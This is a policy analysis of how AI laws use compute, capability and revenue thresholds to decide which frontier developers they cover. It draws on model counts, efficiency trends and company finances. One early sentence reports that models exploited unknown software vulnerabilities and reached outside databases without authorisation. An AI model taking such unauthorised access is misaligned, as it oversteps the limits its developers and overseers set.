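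This approach works well for discrimination in hiring, because an employer can check its own decisions and a regulator can inspect them, but not against someone who wants to build a weapon, who is already breaking the law and will not file an impact assessment. Thezvi, in *newsom vetoes sb 1047*, objected that once developers have built unsafe systems, nobody can enforce restrictions on their users, "let alone on the systems themselves". The comparison with motors also depends on how much the component contributes. A motor gives a bomb maker little they could not get elsewhere, but governments do control the sale of explosives.

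Some harm can also happen before a model has any customers. A thief can steal its weights during training, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A law on lending or medical decisions would not prevent such a theft or break-in. Lawmakers could classify testing and internal research as regulated uses, but they would then be regulating development.

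Use-based laws and frontier laws can operate side by side because they deal with different harms. The Center for Data Innovation criticizes compute thresholds but describes rules on discrimination and surveillance as a separate layer. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) likewise argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that policies with different targets need different criteria for inclusion.

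### Size first, then capability

Hybrid designs, such as Heim and Koessler's, use a size test to choose which models to examine and a capability test to decide what happens next.

An invented example shows which errors a hybrid can correct. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year. Twenty are above a compute threshold, and eight of those have a dangerous ability, as do two of the 980 below it. If the tests were perfectly accurate, the results would be:

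| Rule for imposing heavy duties | Models tested | Harmless models with heavy duties | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Capability alone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Size, then capability | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Size, then capability, plus tests of suspicious smaller models | 20 or more | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The critics are right about a size test used alone, which burdens 12 harmless models and misses two dangerous ones. Adding a capability test requires 20 tests instead of 1,000 and spares the 12, which largely answers the complaint that size tests impose heavy duties on harmless models.

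Newsom's warning about small models still applies, because nobody tests a model that falls below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers questions. The paper still considers compute a useful first screen, but not a way to govern what happens after training.

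A hybrid therefore needs a second criterion that covers dangerous small models. Brundage and colleagues suggest one threshold for general capability and others for specific dangers; crossing any one would bring a model under scrutiny. Toh and Jain's proposal, which concerns who may have access to a model, assigns each model to the highest tier that its capability, autonomy, field of use or safety record indicates, so low compute would not lower the tier of a model that does well on tests of dangerous abilities.

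The EU can put smaller models in the upper tier, but companies have little room to get large ones out. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper from a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out that rebuttals are meant to succeed only "exceptionally" under the Act. Since the upper-tier duties apply unless the company wins, the 10^25 threshold works more like a size test than a first filter. Meyers and colleagues expect the threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience and can judge models on better evidence.

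In 2026, Anthropic proposed to Congress a confidential draft bill that combines a size test with a risk test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. The government could block one only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

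The investor David Sacks said Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would eventually cover far smaller startups, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This would matter more if crossing 10^25 required a startup to pay for repeated outside evaluations than if it led only to an inexpensive test. Safety advocates objected that the bill's conditions for blocking a model would make a dangerous one harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

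## Whether a fixed compute number still picks out the riskiest models

A hybrid law works only if its first filter captures most of the dangerous models, and in nearly every existing law that filter is training compute. Two trends are making a fixed compute threshold less reliable. Companies train larger models each year, so more models exceed the threshold without being among the most capable. They also find better training methods, so a model below the threshold can be more capable than before.

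### Counting the models

In December 2023, GPT-4 was reportedly the only model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33. It believed another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had estimates above 10^26.

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it. It calculates the total from a model's design or hardware where it can, and for many other models it infers the total from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision and ten speculative. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The low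 end of that range is below the American threshold, so Grok-3 was the only model that Epoch could confidently place above it.

Outsiders' estimates of the compute used to train a model near that threshold can differ widely. Epoch's list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. A commenter on the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimated that two Chinese models took about 3 × 10^24 operations each and that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much, or 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26. GPT-4.5 would not meet the states' definition of a frontier model on the first estimate but would exceed the threshold several times over on the second.

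Epoch infers some models' compute from their benchmark scores, so those models can't serve as evidence that compute predicts scores. Epoch's counts show how many models a regulator would have to deal with, but not how dangerous those models are.

### The forecast of more than 200 models by 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (30 May 2025) forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch first projected the largest training run of each year from trends in spending on chips, chip performance per dollar and the length of training runs, which together gave growth of 4.6 times a year. It then assumed that other models would trail the largest one in roughly the same pattern as from 2010 to 2024, simulated models from that pattern, and counted those above 10^26.

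| Models above 10^26 by the start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios differ mainly in how much companies spend and how many models use nearly as much compute as the largest training run. The most expensive training cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

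A regulator might face more models than Epoch counts. Epoch includes only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many users or citations, and leaves out any that companies never announce. It also counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count once.

Epoch's list of actual models stops in mid-2025, so it can't show whether the total is now approaching 30, and the other evidence is mixed. In the second half of 2026, an Epoch AI summary still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. If the largest run had grown 4.6 times a year since Grok-3 came out in February 2025, it would have passed 2 × 10^27 by February 2026. Either growth slowed or developers stopped disclosing their totals, and probably both. An earlier projection in Epoch AI's *Tracking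 large-scale AI models* was also slightly too fast. It had the top models passing 10^26 in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold each year.

Several models from 2026 probably exceed 10^26 operations. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even if each chip were no faster than a good one from 2024, 100,000 of them would pass 10^26 in about 29 days. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* put two other models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud, at about 10^27, assuming around 200,000 chips running for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. Such calculations can show that a particular model is very likely over the threshold, but not whether the industry has produced 10 such models or 30.

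### Less compute for the same ability

Researchers measure efficiency gains by asking how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same score. The usual starting point is Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose data end in 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If an ability first takes 10^26 operations, then after *t* months it takes

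$$C(t) = 10^{26} \times 2^{-t/8}$$

After two years, the compute needed for the same ability has halved three times, from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 operations. A developer could then match a model that American law covers while using barely more compute than the EU threshold. About three months later, the compute needed would fall below that threshold too.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly compute fell for the model that had used the least to reach each level of performance. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was a factor of 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed the whole literature and gave a best guess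 of a factor of 10 a year. At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study based on training experiments, implies a factor of about 2.2 a year.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for a 10^26 ability after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 2 × 10^25 | 34 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 1.25 × 10^25 | 27 months |
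| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10^24 | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 4 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 3 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the slowest estimated rate, a 10^26 threshold chosen for a particular ability stays roughly useful for two or three years, but at the fastest it is obsolete before most laws take effect.

None of these numbers is reliable. Ho's 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Researchers often don't know how much compute was used to train a model, benchmarks become too easy after a few years, and developers can train towards them. Ho also concedes having wrongly assumed in one paper that all laboratories were equally efficient, which may have exaggerated the rate as much as ninefold. MIRI's analysis leaves out proprietary models without good compute figures, though its author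 expects this makes the estimate too low. A direct comparison between two models is easier to trust. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this comparison, Ho estimates a rate of 2 to 5 times a year.

These studies all measure scores on general benchmarks. Nobody in this literature has measured how quickly the compute needed for useful help with a biological weapon is falling, and it might fall faster or slower than the average. The studies establish that a fixed compute threshold loses its original meaning, but they can't show when models below it will have a dangerous ability.

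Efficiency gains may also help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older kind of network it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. If most gains work this way, small developers get much less from them than the headline rates of progress imply. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. They also left out gains from better data and later training. The finding somewhat reduces the concern that a university laboratory working at 10^22 operations could build a riskier model than its compute suggests, but it is less reassuring about a company at 10^25, which already trains at a scale where the gains are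 large.

### Reasoning, distillation and compute at run time

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Then they learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model thereby learns to reason at length before replying. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, though the figure depends on the benchmark.

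Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations for pre-training and 10^24 afterwards. Its total of 1.01 × 10^26 is above the American threshold. With the new methods, it might get the same performance from 10^25 and 10^24, a total of 1.1 × 10^25, which is below that threshold. California and the EU both include reinforcement learning in the total, but they count every operation equally, even though one spent on reinforcement learning can add far more ability than one spent on pre-training.

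The releases of 2025 fit this account. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. A regulator who examined only the model trained with more compute would have examined the weaker one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading model early that year. Anthropic said it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note that Willison (2025) posted. DeepSeek's R1-0528, one of the two Chinese models in the forum estimate, used less than a third of the EU threshold for compute in pre-training.

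Progress also sped up while the compute behind most leading models grew slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on Epoch's general index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

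Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. It was a simple language model by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Distillation may not be the only cause, since better data and algorithms also help small models.

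Finally, a trained model can do more when it runs with more compute, because it can reason for longer or attempt a problem several times. Access to tools such as web search also helps. *Beyond Training* finds that the compute thresholds in the AI Act and the 2023 executive order ignore run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including it in any measure of performance.

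It is hard to see how a statute could count the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^17 operations to write a million tokens of reasoning, which is a billionth of 10^26, so no single task would come near the threshold. Adding up all of a model's use could push it over. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and four times as many to run it, the total would be 2.5 × 10^26. But that total would mostly measure popularity, since a chatbot that answers millions of trivial questions would cross the threshold, while one person running a modest model for a week on a hard and dangerous problem would add almost nothing. The developer also couldn't know the total before release, and the main practical advantage of counting only training compute is that the developer can.

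### The largest runs and the best models

Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that GPT-5 was an exception. In September 2025, Epoch argued that OpenAI had trained a smaller model because it hadn't yet learned to apply the new methods at full size, and predicted that compute would rise again with GPT-6. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra from its largest training run to date. The model entered the capabilities index in first place, scoring 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

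*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated the near-best performance that models had reached after further training at each level of pre-training compute. This rose consistently with compute. Before further training, however, larger models quite often scored below smaller ones. Compute therefore looks like a fair guide to how good a model could become, but a poor guide to how good a particular model is.

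This is enough to justify examining the largest models first, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are safe. The companies with the most chips also tend to have the best data and researchers, so their success is not all due to compute. The model with the highest overall score also need not be the most dangerous. Astra led on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167, and software skill probably matters more for hacking than mathematical skill does.

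### A threshold relative to the leaders

Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run of 10^26 operations was a fifth the size of Grok 4's. After two more years of fivefold growth, a run of that size would be less than a hundredth the size of the largest. One remedy is to set the threshold as a share of the largest run, so that it rises automatically.

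In Epoch's median scenario, 235 models have passed 10^26 by 2030, but only about 11 models that year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest, so a one-tenth rule would give regulators fewer models to oversee. When Grok-3 was the largest model, the rule would have been stricter than the American threshold of 10^26, because it would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Besides the two models above 10^26, that would have covered four more on Epoch's mid-2025 list: GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The rule covers fewer models than the American threshold only once the largest run passes 10^27.

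A company would need to know its competitor's training compute, which is often secret, to tell whether the rule applied. A regulator could collect the totals in confidence and publish a threshold each year. Even then, one company's enormous training run could exempt all the others.

Whether that is acceptable depends on why the best models are dangerous. If the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, a relative threshold covers the right models. If the worry is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, that ability is just as dangerous when ten companies have it, and the threshold could rise while the compute needed for the ability falls. Suppose the largest run reaches 10^28, which puts a threshold of one-tenth at 10^27, while the compute needed for the dangerous ability halves every eight months, falling from 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. A developer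 could then have the ability with one-eightieth of the compute that triggers the law.

The one-year definition of frontier AI from Brundage and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it depends on performance rather than compute. In October 2026, Epoch found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking ability, so it would qualify on that measure however little compute it had used. However, someone has to test a model's performance before applying the definition.

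Ansari reports a more modest proposal from Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Companies would still have a fixed number to plan around. But on Epoch's mid-2025 list, the change would have cut the number of models presumed to pose systemic risk from 33 to two. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4.5 would have been among the models no longer presumed to pose that risk.

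## Which developers each test covers

Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would probably exclude Mistral, while xAI would stay far above it. For existing developers, the difference between those two thresholds matters more than the choice between training cost, revenue and AI spending, which American legislators have argued about since 2024. Every company that outsiders can place above 10^26 operations has high figures on all three financial measures. The financial tests mainly affect laboratories that are growing very fast or that have ample funding but few customers.

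### Coverage in December 2026

SB 1047 never became law and New York replaced its original cost test, so two columns of the table are hypothetical. "In" means a developer falls under the EU's systemic-risk tier, the main duties of SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, or the heavier tiers of the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. A developer outside a heavier tier may still have the lighter duties. "Out (2025)" means the developer's models were below the threshold in mid-2025, though newer ones may not be.

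| Developer | EU 10^25 line | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act as passed | $500 million state test | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In | In | In | In | In (top tier) |
| Anthropic | In | In | In | In | In (top tier) |
| xAI | In | In | In | In | In (top tier) |
| Google | In | In | In | In | In (top tier) |
| Meta | In | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
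| Amazon | Unknown | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
| Mistral | In | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Out (2025) | Unknown | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Unknown | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
| Moonshot | Out (2025) | Out (2025) | Unknown | Out (2025) | Out (2025) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Out | Unknown | Unknown | Out | Out |
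| Thinking Machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Out | Unknown |
| Universities | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Typical fine-tuner | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |

The American tests all combine a compute threshold with a financial one, so falling below either is enough to exclude a developer. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has too little revenue for the states' heavier tier, however large its training runs are. Showing that a developer is covered requires both figures, and the compute figure is usually missing, so every such finding depends on estimates such as Epoch AI's.

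### The four companies in every column

Three of the four are AI laboratories whose finances have become public, in part through leaks.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: over 10^26 (estimated from its chips) | $13.07 billion in 2025 (leaked) | $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025 (leaked) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative estimate) | Nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (leaked); $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (disclosed) | $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 (leaked) |
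| xAI | Grok 4: 5 × 10^26 (estimated) | $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (disclosed) | $16.44 billion of capital spending in the same quarter (disclosed) |

TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) takes OpenAI's figures from documents that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) cites the Financial Times for almost the same revenue and research spending. OpenAI spent $27 billion on research and development over two years, including $7.81 billion in 2024, which is far above the $10 billion that the FRONTIER Act requires for its top tier.

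OpenAI's training compute is less certain, but the company clearly has enough chips. According to Epoch AI, it is the only frontier laboratory to have disclosed its computing capacity over time. Epoch converts the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 into the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a tenth of that fleet would perform 10^26 operations in 17 days. Astra's training on more than 100,000 chips is better evidence than total capacity, which doesn't show how OpenAI used its chips. A month of training at that scale would exceed both 10^26 operations and, at $2 per chip-hour, $100 million.

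Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, as described in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The company published its prospectus in October 2026, and *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the half-year revenue from that filing. Anthropic took in another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

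Anthropic's development spending is harder to find because its compute and infrastructure line includes the cost of serving customers. That line came to $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research site Sacra. Including 2025, the total is about $26 billion. Anthropic would meet the $10 billion condition if development made up two-fifths of that total, even without counting researchers' salaries or 2024 costs. OpenAI spent more than twice as much on research and development in 2025 as on delivering its products, so two-fifths seems like a low estimate for Anthropic.

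xAI is now part of SpaceX. The table gives the results of SpaceX's AI segment, from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Grok 4 would take about 350 million chip-hours at the same speed as before. Its training would therefore have cost about $700 million at $2 an hour, and xAI could have escaped SB 1047's cost test only if chips had rented for less than 29 cents.

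The accounts of xAI and Anthropic show why the FRONTIER Act counts spending regardless of how a company books it. Anthropic rents most of its computing and had capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so a test that counted only capital spending would miss most of what it spends. SpaceX buys its chips, so a test that counted only operating costs would miss much of its spending.

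SpaceX also rents computing to others, including Anthropic, which could spend as much as $84.5 billion through 2029 under its agreements with xAI. The bill counts spending "attributable to" AI training but doesn't specify whose training, so SpaceX's purchase of a chip and Anthropic's rent for it might both count. Neither company needs the extra spending to reach the top tier. But a cloud company that bought $12 billion of chips for its tenants and then trained one modest frontier model of its own might also reach that tier if it had enough revenue.

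The only doubt about Google is whether it meets the compute threshold. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Doubling that would reach the threshold, and Google has almost certainly done so in the three years since, as the industry's largest training runs grew about fivefold a year.

### Anthropic's year below $500 million

If Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, it was about $380 million in 2024. If SB 53 had been in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, that revenue would have put it in the lower tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework. Yet by Epoch's central estimate, Anthropic had just trained one of the first two models above 10^26.

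The affiliate rule would not have changed this, because an investor without control is not an affiliate. Amazon and Google had both invested in Anthropic, and counting either one's revenue would have put Anthropic far above $500 million, but Nolan describes power at Anthropic as firmly concentrated among its seven co-founders.

Anthropic would probably have fared differently under the other American tests. At the central estimate and $2 per chip-hour, Claude Opus 4 would have cost about $208 million, enough to qualify under SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. At the low end of Epoch's range, it would not have met either law's compute condition. The FRONTIER Act has the same compute condition, but Anthropic would easily have met its financial conditions, because its revenue was far more than $50 million and its costs were already in the billions of dollars in 2024.

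SB 53 tests a developer's revenue from the previous year. Anthropic avoided the lower tier because the law took effect in January 2026, which made 2025 the relevant year. Anthropic's revenue that year was nine times the threshold. The next laboratory to grow that quickly will spend a year in the lower tier after its revenue passes the threshold.

### Laboratories with investors and few sales

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced at the start that it would build superintelligence before selling anything else. It is the closest real case to a laboratory that spends heavily and sells nothing. It stays outside the EU's upper tier as long as it puts no model on the market, and its revenue is too low for the states' heavier tier or the FRONTIER Act's $50 million floor. Of the tests in the table, only SB 1047 and the original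 RAISE Act could give such a company heavy duties, which would apply as soon as one training run passed 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells a service for fine-tuning models. Its revenue is too low for the states' heavier tier, but a threshold of $50 million over three years is much easier to reach. Whether it could enter the FRONTIER Act's large tier depends on its compute and on whether it has spent $1 billion.

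### Meta, Mistral and the gap between 10^25 and 10^26

Training Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and training Mistral Large 2 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch labels both estimates low-precision, and the true figure for the first model could easily be below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the estimates are right, Mistral stayed under that threshold for less than three months after negotiators agreed on it. Mistral featured prominently in the European fight, but it has had lighter treatment under American law because its known models are still far below the American threshold of 10^26.

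Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training compute the company disclosed, also falls between the two compute thresholds. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training in mid-2025, was 5.2 × 10^25. Meta would only need to double that to meet every American test, because it already has enough revenue. Microsoft and Amazon also have enough revenue, but neither had a model on Epoch's mid-2025 list even at 10^25. Epoch attributes Microsoft's recent $68 billion of additions to its physical assets to AI-related purchases, but much of such spending pays for serving customers and renting out capacity, so it is a poor guide to the size of Microsoft's own training runs.

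The list also includes Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which has a model trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Aramco trained a successor with ten times the compute and offered it in California, its oil revenue would immediately put it in the heavier state tier. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would stay in the lower tier until it had spent $1 billion on AI.

### Chinese developers

DeepSeek, the critics' usual example of a risky company that a size test misses, was indeed below even the EU threshold with its R1-0528 model of 2025. Moonshot's published figures for Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, are 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives

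$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.55 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

or about 3 percent of the American line.

Some less famous Chinese models are above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch estimates 2.5 × 10^25 for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 3.6 × 10^25 for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus and 1.1 × 10^25 for Huawei's Pangu Ultra. The EU presumption would apply to any of them offered in the Union. This plain compute threshold therefore covers Chinese developers best. The tests with a money condition cover none of these models, because they all also require 10^26.

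The one exception was the distillation clause in the original RAISE Act, which might have covered DeepSeek and Moonshot, two companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling its models. But a training run of 3 × 10^24 operations costs about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a slightly less efficient run could pass the clause's $5 million minimum while a more efficient one would not. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company also met the law's $100 million total, or how much of its training used another company's outputs.

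Being based elsewhere does not by itself exempt a developer. The AI Act applies to whoever places a model on the EU market, and Article 54 requires developers outside the Union to appoint a representative there. New York's law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, as Cooley explains, and a large developer may not deploy one there without a current disclosure statement that names its main owners. California's SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply to conduct outside the state.

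The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which includes a Chinese company with American customers. Its spending test counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce normally means trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese laboratory that pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centres could therefore argue that most of its spending does not count. It might then stay in the lower tier with a budget that would qualify an American rival as large.

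Counting affiliates' revenue could put more developers over the revenue threshold. Alibaba's retail revenue puts it above $500 million whatever its AI business earns. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue should count towards the state test if DeepSeek trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Enforcement is the larger problem. A regulator can fine a company that has offices, customers and bank accounts in its jurisdiction, but it has much less power over a developer that posts a model's weights online and sells nothing locally. Copies already downloaded also keep working regardless of what the developer files. For such models, regulators could more practically target the companies that host them or build products on them, but the state laws mostly don't regulate those companies.

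### Universities and fine-tuners

No university is known to have trained a model using close to 10^25 operations, let alone 10^26. The cost of training at that scale protects universities more than any exemption does. Cooley finds no exemption in California comparable to New York's, so a large private university there could be covered if training costs fell far enough. Tuition and hospital fees can bring in well over $500 million a year, so its first frontier model could put it in California's heavier tier alongside Google. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it unless it also spent $1 billion on AI.

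Companies that adapt someone else's model usually fall outside every test. They use far too little compute to meet the EU's one-third rule or reach SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. The remaining doubt is how the state laws and the FRONTIER Act treat the original training run. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

The doubt matters because these companies are often large. If a court decided that a bank with $50 billion in revenue had "trained" a frontier model by fine-tuning one, the bank would fall into the heavier state tier. It could also become a large frontier developer under the federal bill, since a big bank may well spend $1 billion on AI of all kinds in three years. California's wording makes that result unlikely, but the federal bill's definition is looser and closer to the one in Illinois.

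### What outsiders cannot check

Outside estimates of compute are least reliable near a threshold, where they matter most. When Epoch tested its benchmark method, for example, it estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so a regulator relying on the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Revenue is easier to measure, but press reports often use a different measure from the one in the statute. Epoch AI explains that many reports use annualised revenue, which extrapolates a recent month or quarter to a full year. OpenAI's monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025, a rate of nearly $24 billion a year, but it took in $13 billion during the year. The difference doesn't change OpenAI's tier, but it could matter for a smaller laboratory. One that sells $50 million of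 services in December has annualised revenue of $600 million, but it may have sold only $250 million over the calendar year and belong in the lower tier.

Spending is the hardest figure to check. The FRONTIER Act counts capital costs, but Epoch AI's company database records only yearly compute expenses, not the upfront cost of data centres. The database does not yet cover Alibaba because too little data is available. But Chinese companies are not always more secretive than American ones. MiniMax and Z.ai reported their own compute spending, and Epoch AI could use those figures even though the reporting periods did not match a calendar year.

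In 2027, New York's new office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. Outsiders will then see which companies place themselves in the heavier tier. The list will not show whether a missing company has too little compute, too little revenue or a mistaken view of the law.

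## Who may change a threshold after enactment

A developer's classification can change even if its models and finances stay the same, because lawmakers or officials may move the threshold. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. But if an agency can adjust the threshold, unelected officials decide which companies have duties. Legislators have therefore fought over who can update a threshold as well as over the number itself.

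| Instrument | Who may change the threshold | What they may change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Compute figures | Either |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The 10^25 figure | Either |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | A state agency, from 2027 | Compute figures, but not dollar amounts | Either |
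| SB 53, July 2025 text | Attorney General | Definition of a covered developer | Either |
| SB 53, as signed | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Everything | Either |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Compute, revenue and spending figures | Up only |

The AI Act directs the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty. But the Act sets no date for a review, and the Commission decides what is necessary. It makes the change by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

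SB 1047's $100 million cost test limited how far the state agency could widen the bill's coverage by lowering the compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million bought about 7.2 × 10^25 operations on a good 2024 chip. If the agency had cut the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the bill would have added only developers who used more than 7.2 × 10^25, because the rest would have spent less than $100 million. The cost test did not limit increases, so the agency could have exempted every model then in existence by raising the threshold to 10^28.

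### The federal power to raise but not lower

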